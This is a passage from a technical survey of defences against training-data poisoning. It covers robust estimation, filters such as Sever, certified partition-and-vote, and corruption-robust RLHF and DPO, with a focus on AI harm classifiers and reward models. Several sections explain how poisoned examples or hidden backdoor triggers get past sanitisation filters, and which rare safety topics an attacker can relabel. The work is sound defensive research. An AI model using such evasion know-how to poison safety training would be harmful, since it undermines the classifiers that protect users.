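Diakonikolas and colleagues gave the first fast algorithms whose error does not grow with the dimension d. For Gaussian data with known variances and a corrupted fraction η, the error is of order η√ln(1/η), even against an attacker who sees all the clean points and chooses which to replace. No method can guarantee an error below order η, so at η = 1% the filter's error is about twice the limit, ignoring constants. According to Diakonikolas and Kane, a more elaborate filter achieves error of order η if the attacker can only add points. No fast statistical-query algorithm can achieve this if the attacker can also delete points.

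The guarantee requires the clean data to be stable, meaning that deleting any small share of the clean points barely moves the average of the rest and leaves their variance close to 1 in every direction. Gaussian data are stable once there are about d/η² examples, which is 40 million for the probe, ignoring constant factors. If the developer knows only that the variance is at most 1 in every direction, about d/η examples, or 400,000, are enough, but the error rises to order √η. At η = 1%, that is an error of 0.1 instead of about 0.02, again ignoring constant factors.

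Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016), in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*, independently found a method that also works for data with bounded fourth moments, a condition that limits how often extreme values occur. It first removes distant points or reduces their influence. It then takes the average in the half of the directions with the least variance, where false points cannot have moved it far, and repeats the procedure on the other half. When a single direction remains, it takes the median. The error grows with the dimension d only by a factor of √ln d, which is 2.9 for the probe instead of 63. The method took at most a few seconds on a laptop for 5,000 points with 500 coordinates.

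### From averages to linear classifiers

With unlimited computing time, ERM could learn a linear classifier at almost any malicious noise rate below ε/(1 + ε). But finding the linear rule that disagrees with the fewest labels is NP-hard. Kearns and Li found a similar obstacle for rules that join features with "and". A fast algorithm that finds such rules at close to the highest tolerable noise rate would also improve on the best approximation for set cover, the problem of covering all the items with as few of the given sets as possible. Fast algorithms may therefore tolerate far less noise than is possible in principle.

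This gap took decades to close for linear rules. Shen (2021) traces the progress in *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise*. The table omits constants and some logarithmic factors, so its last column gives only rough orders of magnitude.

| Year | Assumption on the clean inputs | Noise rate a fast algorithm tolerates | At ε = 3% and d = 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | None | ε/d | 0.00075% |
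| 2005 | Uniform on a sphere | ε/d^(1/4) | 0.38% |
| 2009 | Uniform on a sphere | ε²/ln(d/ε) | 0.0076% |
| 2009 | Log-concave | ε³/ln²(d/ε) | 0.00002% |
| 2013 | Log-concave | ε | 3% |

A log-concave distribution, such as a Gaussian, has a single peak and tails that fall off at least exponentially. The first row, from Kearns and Li, allows less than one false record in 100,000. The last row, from *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise* (Awasthi, Balcan and Long, 2013), matches the theoretical limit up to a constant factor.

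Fast algorithms usually minimise the hinge loss instead of the number of disagreements with the labels. This loss is zero for a record clearly on the correct side of the boundary and grows with distance for a record on the wrong side. A few mislabelled records far on the wrong side can therefore outweigh many correctly labelled ones. Awasthi and colleagues note that minimising the hinge loss directly tolerates noise only of order ε²/√d.

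They reach order ε by localisation, which concentrates on the examples near the boundary:

1. Start with a rough rule and keep only the examples in a band around its boundary.
2. Give each of these examples a weight between 0 and 1, so that the weighted variance is small in every direction close to that of the current rule.
3. Among the rules close to the current one, choose the one with the lowest weighted hinge loss, scaled to the width of the band.
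4. Narrow the band by a constant factor and repeat, about log₂(1/ε) times in all.

For ε = 3%, that is five or six rounds. Outside the band, the rules still under consideration give almost the same labels, so a rule that is right on most of the band reduces the overall error by a constant factor. Step 2 is a softer form of the spectral filter. It is also more sensitive, because clean examples in a narrow band vary little across its width, so false records that pull strongly in that direction stand out.

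An attacker can put every false record inside the band. In a dataset of 100,000 records with η = 1%, the 1,000 false records make up 2% of a band that contains half of the honest data, but 25% of a band that contains 3% of it. If the band narrowed much further, false records would outnumber honest ones, so the method cannot reach an error much below η.

Shen proved that essentially the same algorithm needs only about d/ε examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, whereas the original analysis required on the order of d³. For the probe, d/ε is about 133,000. The result extends to nasty noise if the learner can collect a new batch of data in each round and the attacker corrupts a share η of every batch.

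### Constant noise rates when the data have a margin

A classifier can tolerate more corruption if the clean data leave a gap, called a margin, around the boundary. Before 2025, the noise rates that fast algorithms could tolerate still shrank with either the target error ε or the width of the margin. In *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, Shen (2025) gave an algorithm that tolerates a constant noise rate, independent of both, when the data have a wide enough margin and come from at most 64 equally large log-concave clusters. Kearns and Li's limit of ε/(1 + ε) does not apply here because they proved it for learners that must succeed on every distribution.

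Shen's simple algorithm weights the examples once, much as in step 2 above, and then minimises the weighted hinge loss. But the proven constant is only 2⁻³², or about one false record in 4.3 billion. For d = 4,000, the theorem requires more than 500 million examples, even before its logarithmic factor. Shen made little effort to improve these constants, so they probably understate what the algorithm can do.

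### Simple filters and the attacks that beat them

In practice, a common approach is data sanitisation, which means deleting suspicious examples and then training as usual. A simple filter deletes every example that is too far from the centre of its class. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated how much damage an attacker can still do to a linear classifier after such filtering. Let F be the set of examples that the filter would accept, and let the attacker add false examples equal to a share η of the clean ones. For any linear rule θ, the trained classifier's loss on new data is at most about

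(average loss of θ on the clean data) + η × (largest loss of θ on any example in F)

Training picks the classifier with the lowest total loss on the clean and false data together, so its total loss cannot exceed that of any other classifier θ. Each false example that passes the filter adds at most θ's largest loss on F to θ's total. The bound holds for every θ, so the researchers search for the θ that makes it smallest. The search also produces an attack that often comes close to the bound.

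The bound assumes that the loss on the training data is close to the loss on new data, and that the honest examples the filter deletes have little effect on the trained classifier.

Steinhardt and colleagues first tested a filter that uses the true class centres, which a real developer would not know. On two image datasets (handwritten 1s and 7s, and dogs and fish), no attack they tried raised the error above 4%, even when they added 30% false examples. Their bounds guaranteed errors of at most 7% and 10%, respectively. On film reviews, adding 3% false examples raised the error from 12% to 23%, because the many irrelevant features let the attacker's examples get past the filter.

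The filter was much weaker when it estimated the class centres from the poisoned data. With 30% false examples, an attacker could shift the centres and raise the error on the digits to 40%. With 5% or less, the error on both image datasets was still guaranteed to be low.

The same researchers then showed how to bypass several common filters in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018). In *Sever* (2018), Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues ran this attack against a linear spam classifier trained on 4,137 Enron emails. The classifier had an error of 3% on clean data. With 1% false examples, the worst-case error was between 13.4% and 20.5% for the standard methods they compared. These methods included deleting examples that were far from the centre, had a high loss or had a large gradient. Coordinated false examples can get past a filter based on loss because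 the trained model often fits them better than it fits clean data.

### Filtering gradients with Sever

Sever applies the spectral filter to gradients. An example's gradient shows the direction and strength of its effect on the model during training. False examples need large gradients that point in a similar direction to change the trained model much. Sever trains the model, computes each example's gradient and finds the direction in which the gradients vary most. It then deletes the examples whose gradients lie furthest out in that direction and trains again.

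Sever's worst error on the Enron emails was 7.3% with 1% false examples and 13.5% with 3%. At 3%, though, the error stayed at or below 7% for 42 of 48 attacks. In the other six, the first model classified some of the false examples correctly, so their gradients were zero, and Sever could detect them only after deleting the other false examples. A third round of filtering reduced the error to 7.4% or less in all six cases.

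Sever's guarantee requires the honest gradients to have a variance of at most σ² in every direction. The algorithm then ends, with high probability, at parameters where the gradient of the true average loss is at most of order σ√η, regardless of d. For a linear classifier with a convex loss, a small gradient means that the loss is close to its minimum. A neural network can have a small gradient far from the best parameters, so the guarantee does not rule out a poor model.

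The guarantee is loose even for linear classifiers. With the hinge or logistic loss, the bound on the excess over the minimum loss is of order η^(1/4), which is 0.32 at η = 1% before constants. Sever also assumes that no direction in the data has a large variance, but Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that real data often vary a lot in a few directions and little in the rest.

### What a filter could delete from safety data

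The strongest of these guarantees do not fit harm classifiers well. A margin means there are no borderline cases, but a classifier of harmful chemistry questions needs them to learn where the boundary is. Deleting them all would create a margin in the training data, though users would still ask borderline questions. Shen's clusters must also be the same size, so each must contain at least 1.6% of the data, and a topic with 100 examples among 100,000 is far too small. Sever's guarantee for linear classifiers allows examples near the boundary, but only a few.

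Honest examples of a rare topic can look like an attack. Suppose 100 honest prompts in the probe's data (0.1%) lie 63 away from the mean in the same direction, perhaps because they share a technical vocabulary. They raise the variance in that direction to about 5, above the 1.44 that chance would explain, so the spectral filter deletes them. A developer could keep them by tolerating a variance of 5 in every direction, but an attacker with 1% of the data could then move the average by 0.2 instead of about 0.07. The developer could avoid this trade-off by having people check the suspicious examples before deleting them, as long as the checkers' labels are reliable.

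The number of honest examples a filter may delete is small compared with the whole dataset but not with the boundary cases. In the running example, deleting 1,000 honest examples removes 1% of the data but could remove half of the 2,000 boundary cases. Stability does not prevent this, because it is about averages over all the data. The bound by Steinhardt and colleagues has the same weakness, since it assumes that the honest examples lost to the filter hardly matter.

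Filtering deletes more honest examples when the classes are imbalanced. On the Enron data, Sever filtered each class separately and deleted enough examples from each to remove all the corrupted ones even if they were all in the smaller class. If 5% of a harm classifier's examples are harmful and η is 1%, the same setting deletes about a fifth of each class. In a dataset of 100,000 examples, that is about 1,000 of the 5,000 harmful ones, and all 1,000 could be honest if the attacker added only examples labeled harmless.

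Gradient filtering can also help the attacker when false labels outnumber honest ones on a topic. Suppose a topic has 100 boundary cases labelled "harmful", and an attacker adds 200 similar ones labelled "harmless". A classifier with the logistic loss that fits this topic separately will estimate a one-third chance of harm. Each honest example then has a gradient twice as long as that of each false one, and its score, the square of that length, is four times as high. If Sever scores all the examples together and the gradients vary most in this direction, it deletes the honest ones first. When false labels make up only a third of the topic, the false examples score higher and the filter helps, although it would also delete honest minority opinions.

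Hidden triggers can escape the spectral filter because it protects the average, and a backdoor can work without moving the average much. Suppose 250 poisoned examples in the probe's data share a trigger that shifts them by 8 in one direction. They raise the variance in that direction to about 1.16, which is within the range expected by chance, and move the average by 0.02. But clean examples vary by only about 1 in that direction, so a classifier could easily learn to recognise the trigger.

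## Certificates: proving that a prediction survives corrupted examples

Filtering can keep the overall error low, but it doesn't show whether a particular chemistry question gets the right label. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, contrast guarantees about average error with certificates, which concern one trained system and one input. If a prompt has a certificate of 50, the system would give it the same label after any 50 changes to the training data.

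Bounds on average error usually assume that the clean training data and future inputs come from the same distribution. A certificate doesn't need this assumption, because it compares the predictions that clean and corrupted training data would produce on an input the developer already has. However, it guarantees only that the label stays the same, and that label may be wrong even with clean data.

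The developer can compute a certificate from data that may already be poisoned. If the system trained on those data has a certificate of 50 for a prompt, and the attacker made at most 50 changes, training on the clean data would have produced the same label.

### Partition and vote

Levine and Feizi's method has four steps:

1. Assign each training example to one of k parts with a fixed hash function, which computes a part number from the example's own content.
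2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Classify a new prompt with all k models and return the label with the most votes.
4. Subtract the runner-up's votes from the winner's, halve the difference and round down. The result is the certificate.

Adding or removing an example changes only one part, so it affects at most one model. In the worst case, that model switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. With 1,000 parts, an 800–200 vote therefore survives 300 added examples and a 550–450 vote survives 50, or one fewer in each case if ties go to the runner-up. The running example has 100,000 training examples, so these are about 0.3% and 0.05% of the data. Boundary cases tend to split the vote, so they get the weakest certificates.

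A flipped label counts as two changes because it in effect removes one example and adds another, which may be assigned to a different part. The 800–200 vote therefore survives only 150 flips. If the attacker can change only labels, the developer can assign examples to parts by their text alone. Each flip then affects only one part, and the same vote survives 300 flips.

The proof fails if one example can influence several models. Levine and Feizi had to correct earlier code that computed normalisation constants from the entire dataset. A developer who generates 50 variations of an outsider's report before splitting the data would make a similar mistake, because the variations could end up in 50 different parts. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples and fix the random seed for each part.

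A harm classifier can block prompts on less than a majority vote. Suppose it blocks a prompt when at least 200 of the 1,000 models vote "harmful". By the same counting argument, a prompt with 800 such votes stays blocked after 600 changed votes, and one with 550 stays blocked after 350. However, the lower threshold also makes it easier for harmless prompts to be wrongly blocked. One with 150 "harmful" votes would need only 50 more.

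### What small parts cost

A certificate cannot exceed half the number of parts, but more parts leave each model with fewer examples. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results on about 60,000 images of digits, 50,000 of everyday objects and 39,000 of traffic signs. The median certificate is the number of changes at which half of the test images provably keep the correct label.

| Images | Attacker may change | Parts | Median certificate | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of one model |
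|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Anything | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% | 77.0% |
| Digits | Anything | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% | 49.5% |
| Digits | Labels | 3,000 | 645 | 93.9% | 57.7% |
| Objects | Anything | 50 | 9 | 70.2% | 56.4% |
| Objects | Anything | 1,000 | None | 44.5% | 23.2% |
| Objects | Labels | 50 | 25 | 90.9% | 89.1% |
| Objects | Labels | 1,000 | 392 | 89.0% | 75.8% |
| Traffic signs | Anything | 50 | 20 | 89.2% | 73.9% |
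| Traffic signs | Labels | 400 | 176 | 95.8% | 83.6% |

Voting makes up for much of the models' weakness on digits, but not on objects, where 50 images are too few to train a useful network from scratch. The results are far better against an attacker who can change only the labels, because Levine and Feizi could then learn general image features from the whole dataset without its labels. Each model only had to learn how the labels relate to those features. A pretrained language model could supply such features for a harm classifier, provided that the attacker had no access to its pretraining data.

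Rare topics would remain a problem. If a topic has 100 examples and the developer uses 1,000 parts, about 905 of the models are trained on no examples of that topic, so their votes depend entirely on training examples from other topics. To withstand 1,000 added examples, the developer would need at least 2,000 parts of about 50 examples each, and even then only unanimous predictions could be certified.

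### Refinements of the vote

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) lets the models' training sets overlap, so each model can learn from more data. Run-off elections, another refinement, add a second vote between the two leading labels. This helps when there are many possible labels, but not when there are only two.

The basic method assumes that a single false example can reverse a model's vote. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, instead calculate how many label flips each model can withstand, then find the fewest flips that would change enough votes to reverse the prediction. Suppose ten models vote 8–2 and each needs 40 flips to change its vote. The attacker has to change at least three models, so the prediction survives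 at least 119 flips, whereas the basic method would certify only two or three.

With this calculation, fewer parts can give larger certificates. On the object images, one type of model had a median certificate of 219 flips with 10 parts and 173 with 1,000. Levine and Feizi had already reached 392 flips, though with a different type of model. A single unpartitioned model of another type kept some predictions certified up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the data. However, the calculations are exact only for infinitely wide networks, which behave like a simpler kind of model. For real networks, they are approximations that improve with width.

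### Random labels and private training

Another approach, randomised smoothing, uses noise to limit the influence of each label. Levine and Feizi compare their method with this one, which Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues published in 2020. It is equivalent to flipping each training label with a fixed probability q, training a model, repeating this many times and taking the models' consensus prediction. For linear classifiers, Rosenfeld and colleagues could calculate the consensus without training all those models.

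A simple version of the argument shows why this works for two labels. Changing one original label changes the probability of any particular noisy dataset by a factor of at most (1 − q)/q. If q = 40%, this factor is 1.5. If 99.9% of the noisy models call a prompt harmful, then after 15 malicious flips at most 0.1% × 1.5¹⁵, or about 44%, can call it harmless, so the majority still calls it harmful. With q = 10%, the same calculation guarantees the prediction against only two flips. A sharper analysis gives larger certificates, but the trade-off remains, because more noise also makes the models less accurate. On the ten digits, Rosenfeld's method had an accuracy below 60% and could not certify most images against 200 flips. Its median certificate on the object images was 175.

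Differential privacy gives a similar guarantee for whole records. It is meant to prevent a model from revealing whether a particular person's data was in the training set. Private training usually caps each example's effect on an update and adds random noise. In the simplest definition, changing one record changes the probability of any training outcome by a factor of at most e^γ, where γ is the privacy parameter. Changing k records changes it by a factor of at most e^(kγ), a property called group privacy.

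Suppose private training on clean data has a 1% chance of producing a classifier that lets a certain harmful prompt pass. With γ = 1, three poisoned records can raise that chance to at most 20%, and four can raise it to at most 55%. With γ = 0.1, the limit stays below 50% for up to 39 records. To keep it below 50% for the 1,000 poisoned records of the running example, γ would have to be below 0.004, whereas values of 1 or more are common in practice. The guarantee also applies to the chance of a bad result across possible training runs. It doesn't certify the one model that a developer deploys, unless the developer trains many private models and uses their consensus.

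### Predictions with their own corruption limits

The certificates described so far guarantee that a label is unchanged, whereas Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022), in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, aim to guarantee that it is correct. Their learner gives each prediction along with the maximum share of the data that can be corrupted while the prediction is still guaranteed to be correct.

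Suppose 100,000 training prompts have harm scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, a threshold of 0.6 fits all their labels, and the developer knows that some threshold is correct for all honest examples. A new prompt scores 0.65, so it is labeled harmful. Any threshold that calls it harmless contradicts at least 5,000 training labels, those of the prompts scoring between 0.6 and 0.65. If such a threshold were correct, the attacker must have corrupted all of those examples. The label "harmful" is therefore correct unless the attacker controls at least 5% of the data. For a prompt scoring 0.605, the attacker would need only 0.5%.

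Honest mistakes weaken this guarantee. If 1% of the labels are honest mistakes, spread evenly, a threshold just above 0.65 contradicts about 5,900 labels. A developer who knows only that such mistakes make up at most 2% of the labels must subtract 2,000 from that count, which leaves a limit of 3.9%. The prompt at 0.605 then gets no guarantee.

Flexible models are a greater obstacle. A fine-tuned language model can fit almost any set of labels, so some setting of its weights would classify the new prompt as harmless and still match every training label. The limit is then zero for every prompt. This approach suits small classes of rules, where the training data largely determine the labels of new inputs.

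### Bounds computed through training itself

Partition and vote replaces one model with hundreds. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) instead certify a single model by keeping a lower and an upper limit for each weight, so that the limits contain every set of weights an attacker could produce. At every training step, they calculate how far the permitted number of poisoned examples could push the gradient and widen the limits accordingly. A prediction has a certificate if every set of weights within the final limits gives the same label.

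The method typically adds less than twice the ordinary training time, but the limits can become far too wide because it assumes the attacker can push every weight to its worst value at once. In fact, different weights would need different poisoned examples. In a test with 128 training examples, ten weights and one flipped label, the combined width of the limits was 340. An exact calculation gave 15, but took 54 minutes instead of two seconds.

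On digits reduced to 32 features, the method produced its certificates in seconds, while partition and vote took about 20 hours with 3,000 models. Partition and vote gave stronger guarantees at every level of corruption tested. Sosnin and colleagues also fine-tuned the last layer of a small image network on retinal scans, in batches of 6,000 that each included 3,000 scans of a disease new to the network. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original network's until about 600 of those 3,000 scans had false labels. This is a large certified amount, but it covers only one layer of a network far smaller than a language model.

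*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) removes the excess width by putting the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test into one optimisation problem. Solving it gives the worst possible attack and an exact guarantee. The models were single linear layers trained on 80 to 320 examples. On a dataset of 100 examples, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only when fewer than six labels were flipped. For larger attacks, it gave limits that were valid but not exact. Earlier methods that bound the weights step by step could not guarantee any accuracy on these small datasets.

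The exact guarantee covers one random starting point and one order of the training data. It assumes that each poisoned record replaces an honest one, so it fits an insider who alters records better than an outsider who adds them.

### Attackers who watch the model learn

When a developer keeps updating a model on user feedback, attackers can see how the model responds and adjust their next contribution. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) bounds the damage from such an attacker. It assumes that each incoming record belongs to the attacker with probability η and that the attacker knows the model's current weights.

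Bose and colleagues bound the average loss over a long run of updates, not the loss on a single prediction. Suppose there is a function λ of the weights such that, whatever the attacker submits, the current loss plus the expected change in λ at the next update is at most c. When we sum this inequality over many updates, the changes in λ cancel except for its first and last values. If λ stays bounded, the long-run average loss cannot exceed c. They search for the λ that gives the smallest c, and use the result to choose training settings that balance accuracy against robustness.

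They tested linear classifiers on pairs of image classes with 1% to 5% corruption. The losses under the attacks they tried stayed below the certified limits. They also trained a reward model on HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rate answers for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. The model scored each answer with a weighted sum of BERT features. Poorly chosen training settings left it vulnerable, according to both the certificates and the attacks. Better settings lowered the certified loss.

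This test is close to reward-model poisoning, but it used numerical ratings instead of comparisons. Its certificate bounds only the reward model's average loss, so a rare answer could still get a score that a policy can exploit. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines two certificates for the policy itself, learned from a fixed dataset. One is a lower bound on the policy's expected total reward after a given number of changes to the data. The other guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that such changes don't alter the policy's action in a given situation.

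### How much poison any method could survive

The *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* proposes that if the best learner needs k clean examples, no defence trained on N examples can tolerate more than about N/k poisoned ones. If this is true, partition and vote is within a constant factor of the best possible method.

The reasoning resembles Kearns and Li's argument about two rules that produce the same data. Suppose two safety policies differ only on prompts that make up a share p of the data. A learner needs about k = 1/p examples to see even one that tells the policies apart. An attacker can hide the difference by relabeling a share p of the data. In a dataset of N = 100,000 examples with p = 2%, the learner needs about k = 50 examples, and the attacker needs at most N/k = 2,000 false labels.

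Wenxiao Wang, Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proposed the conjecture but proved it only for tasks that require pure memorisation, matching known clusters to labels, or separating classes that each follow a Gaussian distribution.

Partition and vote comes close to this limit when each part has just enough examples for its model to usually be right. If 100 examples make a model right 80% of the time, and its errors all favour the same wrong label, 100,000 examples give 1,000 models and a certificate of about 300. If the conjecture holds, no method could certify more than some constant times 1,000. A developer can raise the limit by finding a learner that needs fewer examples. Wang and colleagues did this by training each model on altered copies of the images in its part. At similar accuracy, the certificates roughly doubled on the object images and more than tripled on traffic signs.

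### Certificates for language models

Partition and vote works with models of any size because it uses only their votes. Ghitu and Wicker (2026) applied it to language models with 1 to 4 billion parameters in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. Their certificates cover the fine-tuning data but not the pretraining data.

In the experiment closest to classification, Ghitu and Wicker trained a model with 1 billion parameters to choose among 150 software tools. They split 50,000 examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each. The median certificate guaranteed that 249 changes, or 0.5% of the data, could not switch the copies' vote to another valid tool call, which is almost the highest number possible with 500 parts. The vote chose the correct tool 67% of the time, so some of the certified choices may have been wrong. The model was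 already right 40% of the time before fine-tuning, and some of the agreement between the copies probably came from this shared starting point.

Running all 500 copies in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for the original model. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made this about six times faster, because the copies could share the earlier layers, but it also lowered the accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163.

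A second experiment used DPO on HH-RLHF, split into 20 parts, so plain voting could certify against at most ten arbitrarily altered comparisons. Ghitu and Wicker measured how often the first token of an answer provably stayed the same. After five changes, this held for 45% to 70% of prompts with plain voting, depending on the model, and for 91% to 96% with run-off elections. After nine, it held for 10% to 46% with plain voting and 42% to 62% with run-off elections.

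These figures treat each prompt separately, as if the attacker could prepare a new poisoned dataset for every one. A real attacker has to use the same dataset for all prompts, so Ghitu and Wicker also calculated how many prompts a single poisoned dataset could affect. For attacks that try to make an answer begin with a chosen harmful token, this calculation raised the provably safe share of prompts after nine changes from 26–55% to 93–99%.

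Voting also helped where the certificates gave no guarantee. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the comparisons with the attack from Fu and colleagues, it succeeded up to 49% of the time against single models but less than 6% of the time against the vote. This may be because each voting model was trained on only a twentieth of the poisoned examples, and the success of a hidden trigger depends largely on how many there are.

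Neither experiment tested a harm classifier or a separate reward model, though the tool-choice result suggests that partition and vote could certify a classifier of this size. The main obstacle would be the computation needed to run hundreds of language models on every prompt, or on every token if the classifier monitors an answer as the model writes it. Linear probes would avoid most of this computation, because they can all read the activations of one language model. A vote among 1,000 probes that each read 4,000 activations takes about 4 million multiplications per token, compared with billions for the language model. The certificate would then cover the probes' training data, but not the data that trained the language model.

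## Preference learning with guarantees against corruption

A certificate covers one prediction at a time, but a policy trained on preferences can give answers that no annotator compared. Another kind of guarantee bounds the policy's loss, meaning how much less true reward it earns on average than the best policy. All the guarantees below require the comparisons to cover the relevant kinds of answer well enough, and most assume linear models.

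### Dropping the comparisons that fit worst

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, a paper first released in 2024, fit the reward model by trimmed maximum likelihood:

1. Fit a linear reward model to the comparisons.
2. Keep the share 1 − η of comparisons that the model considers most probable.
3. Refit the model to these, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the fit hardly improves.

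The developer must supply η. The attacker is as strong as in the nasty-noise model. An attacker who can rewrite answers can make false comparisons fit well, so the method first uses a filter similar to the spectral one to remove extreme feature differences.

In the earlier example of 100 flips among 10,000 comparisons with the same true reward gap, the learner now drops 1% of the comparisons. The figures for the effect of this trimming are again calculations, not published results.

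| True gap | Learned after the attack | Learned after the attack, with trimming | Learned without an attack, with trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 2.80 | 2.99 | 3.24 |

At a gap of 3, the learner drops 100 of the 574 records that favour the worse answer. It can't distinguish the false records from honest mistakes, but dropping any 100 of the 574 nearly restores the original balance. At a gap of 0.02, the attack has already reversed the order of the two answers, so trimming deletes honest records and moves the learned gap further from the true one. In a real reward model, comparisons of other answers with the same features may correct the order.

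### What coverage means

Suppose a reward model scores answers on formality, chemical detail and language. In 99% of the comparisons, the two answers differ only in formality, by one unit. In the other 1%, they differ only in chemical detail, also by one unit. The average squared difference is then 0.99 for formality, 0.01 for chemical detail and 0 for language. An attacker who can corrupt a fraction η = 1% of the comparisons can flip every one that shows whether chemical detail is good or bad.

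Mandal and colleagues use three coverage conditions.

Uniform coverage requires an average squared difference of at least ξ in every direction of feature space. The example fails this condition because of the language feature. Without that feature, ξ would be 0.01, but the theorem also requires ξ to be at least 5η, so it would tolerate at most 0.2% corruption.

A low relative condition number is a weaker requirement because it concerns only the directions that matter for a target policy, the one the learner hopes to match. To compute it, we pair each of the target policy's answers with an answer from the data. For each direction, we then divide how much these new pairs differ by how much the training pairs differ. The relative condition number, α, is the largest of these ratios, and it has to be finite. If the new pairs differ by one unit in chemical detail half of the time, the ratio for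 detail is 0.5/0.01 = 50. The missing language comparisons do no harm if the target policy uses the same language as the data.

The generalised coverage ratio compares the target policy's average features with the variation in the data. If the feature directions are uncorrelated, the ratio is found by dividing the average in each direction by the data's variation in that direction, squaring the results and adding them up. For the ratio to be bounded, this total must stay below a constant ν.

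The second example is the worrying one for safety training. Comparisons about dangerous chemistry are rare in a general dataset, but a policy depends on that direction to handle such questions well.

### Three guarantees and why their rates differ

With uniform coverage, the fitted reward weights are close to the true ones, so a reinforcement learning algorithm that also tolerates corruption can simply maximise the fitted reward. The bound on the loss is nearly proportional to η/ξ, but it contains η × e^√(ln(1/η)) in place of η, so reducing η from 1% to 0.01% reduces the bound about 41-fold instead of 100-fold.

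Without uniform coverage, the weights may be far off in directions that the data barely cover, so the method keeps every reward function that explains the comparisons almost as well as the fitted one. It chooses the policy with the largest advantage over a reference policy under the least favourable of these functions. In the earlier example of a rare answer with 15 wins and 5 losses, a reward of zero would still be plausible, so favouring the answer would not increase this pessimistic estimate of the advantage. Ordinary training with β = 0.1 raised the answer's probability to 86%.

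When the relative condition number is low, the loss grows as the fourth root of η. This slow rate comes from the search for the least favourable reward function, which uses the slope of the best achievable reward with respect to the weights. The existing algorithm returns only the reward, with an error of order √η, and estimating the slope from such values leads to a final error of order √(√η), or η^(1/4). Mandal and colleagues therefore built an algorithm that also returns the policy's average features, which give the slope directly. If the coverage ratio is also bounded, the loss is of order √η.

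These results are far from practical. For single answers with d = 1,000 features and η = 1%, the fourth-root theorem requires on the order of 10²¹ comparisons. Mandal and colleagues have tested their methods only in a simulated grid world.

### Flips before and after privacy noise

If the attacker can change only labels, simpler methods have better guarantees. In *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025) let such an attacker inspect the whole dataset and prove that, under uniform coverage, ordinary maximum likelihood without trimming has a loss proportional to η/ξ.

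This follows from the flip identity. If feature differences have length at most 1, flipping a share η of the labels shifts the average gradient by at most η. The training loss has curvature of at least gξ in every direction, where g is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the possible reward gaps, so the weights can move by at most about η/(gξ). The factor 1/g is about 22 if gaps can reach 3 and about 150 if they can reach 5. Nearly all bounds for learning from comparisons contain such a factor, because the logistic function is almost flat at large gaps.

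Without uniform coverage, pessimistic RLHF has a loss of order √η if the data cover the target policy. DPO achieves the same rate, but only if the data cover every policy in the class, because it has no pessimistic step.

Zhou and colleagues also study privacy noise. To protect annotators, software can flip each label with a known probability before the developer sees it. With a privacy parameter of γ = 1, that probability is about 27%. If 70% of annotators prefer answer A, about 59.2% of the private labels do. The learner subtracts 26.9 points and multiplies by

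c = (e^γ + 1)/(e^γ − 1) ≈ 2.16

to recover 70%. An attacker who changes 1% of all labels from A to B before the software adds noise lowers the recovered figure to 69%. Making the same change afterwards lowers it to 67.8%, because the learner multiplies the attacker's shift by c too. The general bounds show the same difference, with √η becoming c√η and η/ξ becoming cη/ξ. Stronger privacy makes late corruption worse. At γ = 0.1, c is about 20.

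The lower bound for numerical rewards described earlier implies that no learner can guarantee a loss below order η, so the rate under uniform coverage is optimal in η. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that the factor 1/ξ is also necessary. They don't know whether √η is the best possible rate under weaker coverage.

### Sharper rates when chance picks the labels

Weng, He and Zhou (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, prove a loss bound of order η without assuming uniform coverage, and for general policy classes, not only linear ones. The bound applies to an existing algorithm that fits the labels by squared error, and improves on the best previous bound of order √η. With privacy noise, the corruption term is η if the attacker acts before the noise is added and cη if the attacker acts afterwards. Both terms are optimal up to a coverage factor.

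But their attacker is weaker, because the corrupt labels are chosen at random and the attacker can't concentrate on one topic. With η = 1%, random corruption can shift the share of labels favouring an answer by at most 1 percentage point on any kind of comparison, so the mean squared error is at most 0.0001 and its square root at most 1%. An attacker who picks the labels can reverse all of them in a region that holds 1% of the data. If honest annotators agreed there, the mean squared error is 0.01 and its square root is 10%. Policy bounds start from this square root, which explains the gap between η for random corruption and √η for chosen corruption. Weng and colleagues leave attackers who adapt to the data as an open problem for general policy classes.

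They also give the first guarantees for private and corrupted labels in online training, where the policy generates new answers for annotators to compare. In this setting, the bad labels in each round may depend on earlier rounds, and the loss is again of order η.

The next table leaves out privacy noise and all factors other than η.

| Source | What the attacker controls | What the data must cover | Loss | Reduction when η falls from 1% to 0.01% |
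|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandal and colleagues | Any share η of whole comparisons | Every direction | Nearly η | 41-fold |
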